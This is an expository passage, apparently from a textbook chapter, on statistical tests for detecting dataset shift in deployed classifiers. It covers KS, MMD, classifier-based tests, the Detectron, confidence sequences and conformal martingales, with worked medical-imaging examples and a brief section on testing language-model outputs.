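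*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the two ways a test can fail. A type I error is a false alarm, and α limits its probability. A type II error is a missed shift. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real shift, and it depends on the size of the shift and the number of inputs. A test with little power will usually fail to reject the hypothesis of no shift, whether or not the data has shifted, so a high p-value is not evidence that nothing has changed.

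Computing a p-value requires knowing how much the statistic varies by chance. A permutation test estimates this from the data. If both samples come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "recent" are arbitrary. The test therefore pools the inputs, divides them again at random many times, and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of these divisions whose statistic is at least as large as the original.

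Suppose three old scans have brightness 1, 2 and 3, and three new ones have 5, 6 and 7. There are 20 ways to divide six scans into an old and a new group of three. Only the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped give such a large difference in mean brightness, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Three scans per group can never give a significant result at the 5% level, however different the groups are. With four per group, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

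Inputs that depend on each other have to be shuffled as a unit. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) shuffled whole mammography exams, each containing four images of one patient. Shuffling the images separately would have treated them as independent evidence and caused too many false alarms.

### Reducing each input to a few numbers

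A shift may affect patterns across many of an image's pixels while hardly changing any single pixel. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore compared several ways of reducing each image to a short vector before applying a two-sample test to the vectors. When they tested each component of the vectors separately, they corrected for the number of tests.

Some of their reductions ignore the labels. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the images vary most, and a random projection picks directions at random. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They used the compressing half, both trained and untrained. Each of these reductions produced 32 numbers per image. Other reductions use the label classifier and keep either its ten softmax probabilities or only its predicted label. Any reduction can hide a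 shift, because many different images map to the same vector.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one component at a time. Let F_p(z) be the share of reference inputs whose component is at most z, and F_w(z) the same share for recent inputs. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

Z = max_z |F_p(z) − F_w(z)|

Ten softmax outputs require ten such tests. If the tests were independent and each used a level of 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so here the hypothesis of no shift is rejected only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005. This keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5% even if the outputs depend on each other, as softmax outputs do because they add up to one.

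With n inputs on each side, the gap needed for rejection at level a is approximately

√(−ln(a/2)/n)

For a = 0.005 and n = 100, the test detects a shift only if the two cumulative distributions differ by about 0.245 or more for at least one output. With 100 times as many inputs (10,000 on each side), it can detect a gap one-tenth as large, about 0.0245. The correction raises the required gap only modestly, since a single test at the 5% level would need a gap of 0.19 with 100 inputs.

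The chest-scan classifier has three outputs, which lowers the required gap to 0.22 for 100 scans on each side. If the classifier is nearly always right and confident, a rise in pneumonia from a tenth to a third creates a gap of 0.23. The test would then detect the bad winter a little more than half the time. With 1,000 scans on each side, the required gap is 0.07 and detection is almost certain.

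### Maximum mean discrepancy

A shift that changes only how the components vary together leaves every separate KS test unaffected. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors instead. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Rabanser and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance between inputs in the pooled samples. For m reference inputs x_i and n recent inputs x′_j, the estimate is

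MMD² = [1/(m² − m)] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n² − n)] Σ_{i≠j} k(x′_i, x′_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, x′_j)

The unbiased estimate of squared maximum mean discrepancy adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. With σ = 1, reference values of 0 and 1 and recent values of 2 and 3 give an estimate of 0.53. If the reference values are 0 and 2 and the recent values are 1 and 3, each value is closer to the other sample than to its own, and the estimate is −0.52. Negative values are possible because the estimate averages zero when the two distributions match. A permutation test gives the p-value.

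The kernel also defines a set of features for each input, and MMD is the distance between the two distributions' average features. With k(x, x′) = x·x′, the features are the components of x, so MMD detects only a change in the mean. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) describes a test of this kind that compares a neural network's mean outputs on two sets of images. The exponential kernel defines infinitely many features, and its MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

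That guarantee assumes unlimited data. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) points out that kernel tests may have little power in high dimensions. One reason is that the distances between inputs become nearly equal, so their similarities hardly vary. MMD also compares every pair of inputs, which means about 200 million pairs for two samples of 10,000 inputs each. Rabanser and colleagues ran it only on batches of up to 1,000 inputs.

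### Training a classifier to separate the samples

Lopez-Paz and Oquab use a classifier to test for shift. They label the reference inputs 0 and the recent inputs 1, train a two-way classifier on part of the data, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing, so the number of correct answers among n held-out inputs follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. They compute the p-value from this distribution.

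Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε. The approximate power is

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and z is 1.645 for a 5% level. With 200 held-out inputs, the test rejects if the measured accuracy exceeds about 55.8%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% has a power of 89%, and one with 55% has a power of 41%. Using more of the data for training may raise ε but leaves fewer inputs for the test.

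Lopez-Paz and Oquab also tested the method on text, using it to distinguish categories of machine-learning papers, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience. With 138 to 394 test papers, a small neural network had a power of 100% on all five pairs of categories, compared with 88% to 100% for MMD.

### Testing the classifier's outputs

A hospital that already has a label classifier can use the classifier's predictions as the reduced representation. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced this method as black-box shift detection. In its example, a classifier is trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and in January it labels 5% of patients as having pneumonia. Since the classifier is the same, its inputs must have changed.

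Let ŷ be the predicted label. Under label shift, scans of each disease look the same as before, so the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate. The frequency of each prediction among recent scans is therefore

w(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) w(y)

The probabilities p(ŷ | y) form the confusion matrix, with one column for each true label. If the matrix is invertible, only one set of disease frequencies can produce a given set of prediction frequencies. The prediction frequencies then match the reference if and only if the disease frequencies do, so a test on ŷ is a valid test for label shift. Solving the equation for w(y) gives the new disease frequencies, which can be used to correct for label shift.

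The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose it predicts pneumonia for 90% of pneumonia scans and 10% of the others. When pneumonia rises from a tenth of scans to a third, the share of scans it labels pneumonia rises from 18% to 37%. That is a change of 19 points, compared with 23 for a perfect classifier, so detecting the shift takes about 50% more scans. But if the classifier can't tell pneumonia from cancer, its confusion matrix has two identical columns and can't be inverted. Cancer could then replace pneumonia without changing the mix of predictions.

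The argument also assumes that every disease in the recent scans was present in training. If a new disease appears and the classifier labels most scans of it as pneumonia, the test may well detect a change, but the change will show up in the equation as an increase in pneumonia.

For every kind of shift, a change in the distribution of outputs is evidence that the inputs have changed, because if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of outputs does too. But the inputs can change without affecting the distribution of outputs. For example, a new scanner could alter every image and leave the frequencies of the predictions unchanged.

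Lipton and colleagues tested their method on MNIST by removing some of the fives from one of the two samples being compared. When half the fives were missing, a KS test on the classifier's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the pixels. The KS test did nearly as well as a test that used the true labels, and its power grew as they trained the classifier longer.

### How many inputs detection takes

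*Failing Loudly* measured detection over a wider range of shifts. Rabanser and colleagues changed only the test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added noise, created adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to fool a classifier), removed images of one class, and rotated, moved and enlarged images. They also combined some of these changes. They varied the strength of the shifts and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They averaged each result over five random splits of the data and used a significance level of 5%.

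The table gives the percentage of shifts detected by each selected method, by the number of test images. The chi-squared test compares how often each predicted label occurs.

| Representation and test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS tests | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted label, chi-squared test | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
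| Untrained autoencoder, KS tests | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | not tested |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | not tested |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

Separate KS tests on the softmax outputs worked best overall. Testing only the predicted labels, which discards the classifier's confidence, detected far fewer shifts. The classifier two-sample test did badly on small batches, presumably because it trains on only half the images, and five images from a batch of ten are too few.

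The averages depend on which shifts Rabanser and colleagues included. Using 20 images, the softmax test detected every batch that contained only images of the digit 0 (in CIFAR-10, only the first class). Even with 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise 10% of the time, not far above the false alarm rate.

Removing images of one class is a pure label shift, the case that Lipton and colleagues' theory covers, yet the test detected it only 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. The KS threshold explains these rates. Each class makes up a tenth of the images, so removing all of it creates a gap of about 0.1 in that class's output. Removing half creates a gap of 0.047, and removing a tenth creates one of only 0.009. With 10,000 images on each side, the threshold is 0.0245, so the test can detect two of the three removals, missing only the smallest. With 1,000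 recent images, the threshold is between 0.057 and 0.077, depending on the size of the reference sample, so the test can usually detect only the complete removal.

Shifts that affect few inputs are hard to detect for the same reason. Suppose a share π of the recent inputs is OOD, and let F_q be the cumulative distribution of some output on those inputs. Then

|F_p(z) − F_w(z)| = π |F_p(z) − F_q(z)| ≤ π

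When 10% of inputs are OOD, the gap can't exceed 0.1, well below the 0.245 required with 100 inputs. When Rabanser and colleagues shifted 10% of images, the softmax test detected 25% of the shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. When they shifted all images, it detected 64% and 86%. The 25% is probably too high, because two of the ten kinds of shift combined two changes, and the 10% applied to only one of them. The test almost always detected the other.

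If one scan in a thousand shows a new disease, the hospital would need nearly five million scans in each of the two samples for the gap to reach the threshold, even if the classifier's outputs for the new disease were completely different from its usual ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single inputs may be more suitable when few inputs are affected.

### Why the test cannot pick out an input

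Suppose 1,000 reference scans include 100 with pneumonia and 1,000 recent scans include 333. The test can show that pneumonia has become more common, but nothing distinguishes the 233 additional cases from the 100 that the hospital would have expected, so no scan is OOD on its own. If the batch contains scans of a new disease, those scans do differ from the reference scans, but KS and MMD summarise the whole batch in one number and don't identify which scans are different.

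A classifier trained to separate the samples gives each input a score. Its ideal output rises with w(x)/p(x), the same ratio that WOODS learns from unlabelled data. Rabanser and colleagues used these scores to find the images most typical of a shift. But a high score means only that such inputs have become more common, so in a bad winter ordinary pneumonia scans would score highest. Rabanser and colleagues also looked for inputs whose removal would make the difference between the samples less significant, but found nothing notable.

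The high-scoring images can still help explain a shift. Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, which should come from one distribution. Many of the highest-scoring images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shift is real but hard to see, and detecting a shift doesn't establish whether it harms the classifier.

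### Different representations catch different shifts

The shifts in *Failing Loudly* mostly damage images or change the mix of classes. Both affect a classifier's predictions, which favours tests on softmax outputs. Roschewitz and colleagues resampled real chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to change the disease frequencies, the share of female patients or the mix of scanners. They compared KS tests on the classifier's outputs with MMD on features from separate image encoders.

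The output tests were better at detecting changes in disease frequency, of which the feature tests detected less than half on average. The feature tests were better at detecting the other changes. On X-rays, the output tests detected under 5% of changes in the share of female patients. With 250 mammography exams, they detected 25% of scanner changes, while MMD detected at least 80% with every trained encoder. A good classifier should give the same diagnosis whichever scanner took the image, so a change of scanner is hard to detect from its outputs.

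The choice of encoder also made a large difference. Encoders trained without labels detected an average of 85% of the changes in patients' sex from 250 images and all of them from 1,000. In one dataset, encoders trained to predict labels, including the diagnostic classifier's own encoder, missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% even with large batches. One encoder trained without labels on ordinary photographs sometimes did better than encoders trained on the type of medical image being tested.

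Running both tests and applying a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values combined their strengths. With 1,000 images, the combined test detected nearly every type of shift more than 80% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed near 5%, except on mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

Roschewitz and colleagues then looked for the cause. They estimated the new disease frequencies, resampled the reference images to match them, and tested again. They attributed the change to label shift if the features no longer differed, and otherwise concluded that covariate shift was present. With 1,000 images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of pure label shifts and 85% of combined shifts on average. It has no category for a new disease, which it would probably classify as covariate shift.

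### Learned kernels

The exponential kernel judges similarity only by distance, although the same distance may matter in one region of the data and not in another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network φ to define the similarity. Their kernel is

k(x, x′) = [(1 − ε) k₁(φ(x), φ(x′)) + ε] k₂(x, x′)

where k₁ and k₂ are exponential kernels on the features and the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The ε term ensures that MMD is still zero only for identical distributions, even if the network learns poor features.

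For large samples, the test's power depends mainly on √n MMD²/s, where s measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore train the kernel to maximise MMD²/s. They divide by s because multiplying the kernel by ten raises MMD² tenfold without improving the test. They train on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest, because a kernel fitted to chance differences would make those differences look significant.

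They also prove that the classifier two-sample test is almost a special case of MMD. If the kernel is ¼ when the classifier assigns both inputs to the reference sample and zero otherwise, MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and ½. This kernel ignores the classifier's confidence, but an alternative test takes it into account by comparing the classifier's average output on the two samples.

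The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test detected a difference. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of test images intended to come from the same distribution as CIFAR-10. For this comparison, the tests used 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,031 for testing. The other columns compare real MNIST digits with digits from a generative model.

| Test | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | Digits, 200 per sample | Digits, 400 per sample |
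|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, learned deep kernel | 74.4 | 55.5 | 99.6 |
| MMD, tuned exponential kernel | 31.6 | 18.8 | 36.3 |
| Classifier accuracy | 45.2 | 19.3 | 64.6 |
| Classifier's average output | 52.9 | 23.4 | 70.6 |

The creators of CIFAR-10.1 had tried a test similar to the classifier accuracy test and found no significant difference, but Liu and colleagues' result suggests that the earlier test lacked power. A deep kernel had a much smaller advantage on particle-physics data with only four dimensions, where its average power was 57.9%, compared with 56.4% for the tuned exponential kernel.

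Roschewitz and colleagues chose not to learn a kernel because it would require training for every new batch, a burden for a system that checks its inputs continuously. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* also requires training. It learns a projection of the data, then measures the Wasserstein distance between the projected samples.

### Text and language models

Two-sample tests can also compare the outputs of language models. A company that sells access to a published model may have compressed it, fine-tuned it or added a watermark without telling users. *You've Changed* (2025) reduces generated text to linguistic features and applies KS tests to detect such modifications. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD with a kernel that compares the text directly. The kernel counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token, and is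 zero for completions of different prompts.

A stricter kernel that counts only identical completions would detect any difference given enough data, but long completions almost never repeat in a small sample. Counting matching positions gives partial credit to completions that match only in part, but it can miss some differences, and one extra word near the start of a completion can misalign everything after it.

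Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages, with completions of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 completions per prompt from each source, their test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. The test was much weaker when the only change was storing the model's parameters in 16 bits instead of 32. It could detect fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were not.

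They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed significantly from those of the published models. Some differed more than the outputs of a different model would have.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) applies a two-sample test within a single exchange. It compares a language model's internal vectors for the tokens of a prompt with those for the tokens of its response, to look for signs that the model has made something up. The test statistic is the number of prompt tokens whose nearest neighbour, among all the tokens, also belongs to the prompt. With 100 prompt tokens and 20 response tokens, the count would average 100 × 99/119, or about 83, if the labels "prompt" and "response" were assigned at random. A count well above that means the two sets of vectors occupy different regions.

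Zakharov and colleagues report that the test is competitive with kernel and graph-based methods at detecting invented content and machine-written text. Its p-values are less reliable than its rankings because the tokens in a text depend on each other, like the images in a mammography exam. An accurate response can also differ from its prompt just because it is an answer rather than a question.

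## Monitoring over time and telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that the difference they found between MNIST's training and test sets does not harm a digit classifier. They had a similar result with COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They trained a classifier on views from one half of the circle around each object and tested it on views from the other half. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

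With enough data, even a trivial difference is significant in a two-sample test. With a million chest scans in each sample, KS tests on the classifier's three outputs reject when the gap between the samples' cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.002. If pneumonia rose from 10% to 10.3% of scans, an accurate classifier's outputs would show a gap of nearly 0.003. The tests would usually raise an alarm, although the change hardly affects the error rate.

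Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define harm by the classifier's risk, which is its expected loss. If R_p is the risk on ID inputs and R_w the risk on recent ones, a shift is harmful when

R_w > R_p + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the largest increase that the operator will tolerate. Whether this holds doesn't depend on whether the shift is a covariate shift or a label shift. Suppose the classifier mislabels 2% of clear scans and 10% of pneumonia scans, and ignore cancer. When pneumonia rises from a tenth of scans to a third, the error rate rises from 2.8% to 4.7%. If pneumonia were the easier class, the same bad winter would lower the error rate.

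Measuring risk directly requires the correct labels, which recent inputs usually lack. The operator can pay for a few labels or try to infer harm without them.

### Labelling the most typical inputs

Rabanser and colleagues use a classifier two-sample test to rank recent inputs by how typical they are of the shift. They then obtain true labels for the top-ranked inputs and measure the label classifier's accuracy on them. Low accuracy suggests a harmful shift. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the inputs in the sample.

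The result is a warning rather than an estimate of overall accuracy, because the labelled inputs are deliberately unrepresentative. Suppose 5% of recent scans come from a new scanner, and the classifier is 60% accurate on those and 95% accurate on the rest. The labelled scans would suggest an accuracy of 60%, while the accuracy on all recent scans is still about 93%. The 60% figure is useful if the hospital plans to use the new scanner for everyone, but otherwise it exaggerates the harm.

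### Models that disagree on new data

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes the Detectron, a test that uses unlabelled inputs to infer whether a shift is harmful. It checks whether the training data determine the labels of the new inputs. If other models can fit the training data equally well but label the new inputs differently, the training data don't show that the deployed model's labels are right.

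Let f be the deployed classifier, N the number of labels and Q the set of new inputs. The Detectron trains a second model g to predict the correct labels on the original training data and to disagree with f on Q. If g_c(x) is the probability that g gives label c, the loss on a new input is

−[1/(N − 1)] Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log g_c(x)

This loss is smallest when g gives f's label zero probability and the other labels equal probability. If f labels a scan "pneumonia" and g gives 90% to "pneumonia" and 5% each to "clear" and "cancer", the loss is 3.0. If g instead gives 50% each to "clear" and "cancer", the loss falls to 0.69.

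The Detectron multiplies this loss by λ = 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of new inputs. With 20 new scans, λ is 1/21. If each correct training label is worth 1 point and each disagreement is worth λ, disagreeing on all 20 scans is worth 20/21 of a point, less than one correct training label. So g should disagree only where it can do so without getting more training labels wrong. Training also stops early if accuracy on held-out ID data falls by more than 5%.

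The full test has four steps:

1. Train g to disagree with f on Q, and remove the inputs on which it succeeds.
2. Train another model on the remaining inputs, and repeat until there are five models or no inputs left. The disagreement rate is the share of Q on which at least one model disagreed with f.
3. Apply the same procedure to 100 random sets of held-out ID inputs, each the same size as Q.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on Q is higher than 95% of the rates on the ID sets.

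The third step is necessary because the models can overfit and learn to disagree on ID inputs too. It also lets the Detectron train and test on the same new inputs, which helps a lot when there are only ten of them. A variant averages the predictions of f and the new models and compares the entropy of these averages on Q and on ID inputs.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which each method detected a shift, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The column headings give the number of new inputs. The heart disease data are patient records from health systems in several countries.

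| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS tests | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 | 13 | 46 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 | 13 | 64 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 | 15 | 98 |
| MMD, learned deep kernel | 24 | 5 | 42 | 69 | 9 | 27 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 | 24 | 82 |
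| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 |

With ten Camelyon17 tissue images from a new hospital, the Detectron nearly always detected the shift, while no other method in the table did so even half the time. The heart disease comparison is less fair, because the Detectron and the classifier two-sample test used decision trees and the other methods used a small neural network.

All three shifts lowered the deployed model's accuracy, so the table shows that the Detectron detects harmful shifts but not that it ignores harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues prove only that enough extra disagreement implies a covariate shift. Another model may also disagree with f on inputs that f gets right. Their evidence that disagreement is linked to error is that f's accuracy rose on the remaining inputs as the models removed the ones they disagreed on. The Detectron can also miss a harmful shift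 if the model family is too simple. If every model in the family that fits the training data makes the same mistake on the new inputs, none of them will disagree.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Other methods try to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled ID inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. It then uses the share of new inputs above the same threshold as the predicted accuracy. If the chest-scan classifier is 92% accurate on labelled ID scans, ATC sets the threshold so that the model's confidence exceeds it on 92% of them. If the model's confidence exceeds that threshold on only 85% of recent scans, the predicted accuracy is 85%.

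Neighbourhood invariance measures how often the predicted label stays the same when an input is slightly altered. Agreement methods measure how often different models give the same label. Confidence optimal transport compares the model's predictions on the new data with the true label frequencies in the in-distribution data, and a variant called COTT adds a threshold.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual accuracy. A value of 1 means the method ranked the models correctly, and a negative value means it tended to reverse their order. The table shows the four methods they found most effective overall.

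| Test data | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Celebrity faces, blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
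| Chest X-rays, women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The methods do best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies used most often. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures in the last two rows to spurious correlations. Most blond people in the celebrity training photographs are women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence then predicts high accuracy where the model is wrong.

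COTT probably has another problem here, because every patient in the X-ray test group is ill. A perfect model would label them all ill, so its predictions would be very different from the mix of ill and healthy patients in the ID data, and COTT would predict low accuracy for it. Yu and colleagues also tested five of the other methods on groups with a single label but no strong spurious correlation, and average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. Having a single label therefore doesn't by itself explain those methods' failures.

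Even a correlation of 1 might not help the hospital. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points still ranks the models perfectly, but a hospital with one classifier needs to know the accuracy itself.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Suppose the hospital tests each day's scans at a significance level of 5%, and nothing ever changes. If the daily tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

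1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

Over a year, the hospital should expect about 18 false alarms. If it adds each day's scans to a growing sample, the tests become dependent, but the probability of at least one false alarm still grows as testing continues. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary confidence bound meant to fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure soon passed 10%.

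A Bonferroni correction can divide the 5% among all future tests, for example by giving test number i a level of 0.05 × 6/(π²i²). These levels add up to 5%, but by day 30 the level is only 0.003%, so the test can detect only large shifts. The correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between successive tests on a growing sample.

### Tracking the risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of bounds that hold at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. From labelled ID data, they compute an upper bound U on R_p. After each new labelled input, they update a lower bound L_t on R_w, and they raise an alarm if

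L_t > U + ε_tol

If U fails with probability at most 2.5%, and the probability that any bound in the sequence L_t fails is also at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. With U at 7% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the recent error rate passes 12%. Larger increases take less time to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase.

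The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs true labels for at least some inputs. These can arrive late, so a hospital could use later diagnoses. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on several corruptions of MNIST with a tolerance of 10 points. The alarm was triggered consistently only by moving the digits off-centre, although to a person this looks like one of the mildest changes.

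If the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can delay detection of a recent failure. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 scans and then jumps to 20%. The average doesn't reach 12% until 875 more scans have arrived, and the lower bound passes 12% even later. One remedy is to start a new test at every input and raise an alarm when any test detects a failure. This limits how often false alarms occur on average, but no longer limits the probability of ever raising one.

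### Conformal p-values for single inputs

A hospital may also want to limit false alarms when it judges scans one at a time. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to convert any OOD score into a p-value. It needs n calibration inputs, which are ID inputs that played no part in training the score. If S is higher for inputs that look more OOD, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

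u(x) = [1 + (number of calibration inputs with a score of at least S(x))] / (n + 1)

If only one of 99 calibration scans scores at least as high as a new scan, the new scan's p-value is 2/100, or 2%. An ID scan is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores, so the probability that its p-value is at most 5% is itself at most 5%, for any score and any distribution.

This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. With 99 calibration scans and a 5% threshold, the actual false alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 999 scans, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues also construct more conservative p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these may detect fewer outliers.

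The guarantee doesn't cover how many OOD inputs the detector catches, because the argument for it uses only ID inputs. If S were a random number, the p-values would still be valid, but the detector would flag about 5% of scans whether they were ID or showed a new disease. A misleading score can catch even fewer OOD inputs than a random one. For example, the likelihood of a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives valid p-values for new CIFAR-10 photographs, but a detector that flagged low likelihoods would almost never flag an image of a house number.

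P-values that share a calibration set depend on each other, so combining them also requires care. Fisher's method is a standard way to test whether a whole batch is ID, and it adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Bates and colleagues show that if there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs and both sets are large, a Fisher test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

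The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure provably limits the average share of flagged inputs that are really ID to a chosen level α. For m inputs, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With α = 10%, flagging a single scan among 1,000 requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which takes at least 9,999 calibration scans.

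### Betting against no change

A conformal test martingale turns a stream of conformal p-values into a sequential test. It computes each p-value by comparing the new input with all the earlier ones, breaking ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each p-value before computing it. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which is 1.4 when p is 0.1 and 0.6 when p is 0.9.

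Without a shift, the factor averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that the money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c, because otherwise a bettor who stopped on reaching c would have more than 1 unit on average. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off when there is no shift, and 14 successive p-values of 0.1 would trigger it.

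These martingales usually score an input by how badly the model predicted its true label, but they test for change rather than harm. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, they behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They also missed a harmful shift present from the first input, because later inputs resembled the earlier ones.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to ignore mild covariate shift by weighting each calibration input by an estimate of the density ratio w(x)/p(x), so that the comparison set resembles the recent inputs. Suppose older patients, for whom a model makes larger errors, rise from 10% to 80% of cases. Each older patient then gets a weight of 8 and each younger one a weight of about 0.22. The calibration set has 90 younger and 9 older patients, and only five of them, all older, have larger errors than a new older patient.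 Counting the new patient, 6 of 100 patients have errors at least that large, so the unweighted p-value is 6%. The weights of all 100 patients add up to 100, so the weighted p-value is 6 × 8/100, or 48%, which is unremarkable.

WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone and starts adjusting the weights when that one detects a change. If only the second martingale grows, the covariate shift is mild. If both grow, the shift is too extreme for the weights to correct, perhaps because the calibration set has no similar patients. If only the main martingale grows, the rule linking inputs to labels has probably changed. On CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when a minority of images were slightly brighter, but it did when 70% were much brighter. An unweighted martingale raised an alarm even at the mild change.

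The limit on false alarms assumes that the estimated density ratio is correct, so an alarm may mean only that the estimate is poor. WATCH also stops adding inputs to the calibration set once it starts adjusting the weights. That seems to bring back the dependence that Bates and colleagues describe. If so, the limit would hold only approximately.

The table shows how many inputs it took on average to raise an alarm after the rule linking inputs to labels changed, for three numerical datasets. The first two columns use a 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The last two use a looser standard, an average of 20,000 inputs between false alarms.

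| Data | WATCH, strict | Risk tracking, strict | WATCH, loose | Risk tracking, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detects shifts more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's method under the strict standard, but the difference is small on two of the three datasets under the loose standard. Unweighted martingales were as fast as WATCH, so the speed comes from the betting, not the weights. Prinster and colleagues also set the tolerance for risk tracking to zero. A hospital that can accept a small rise in errors has reason to prefer risk tracking despite the delay, because WATCH has no setting for how much harm is acceptable. Both methods require the true labels of recent inputs.

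## Generalising across a shift instead of flagging it

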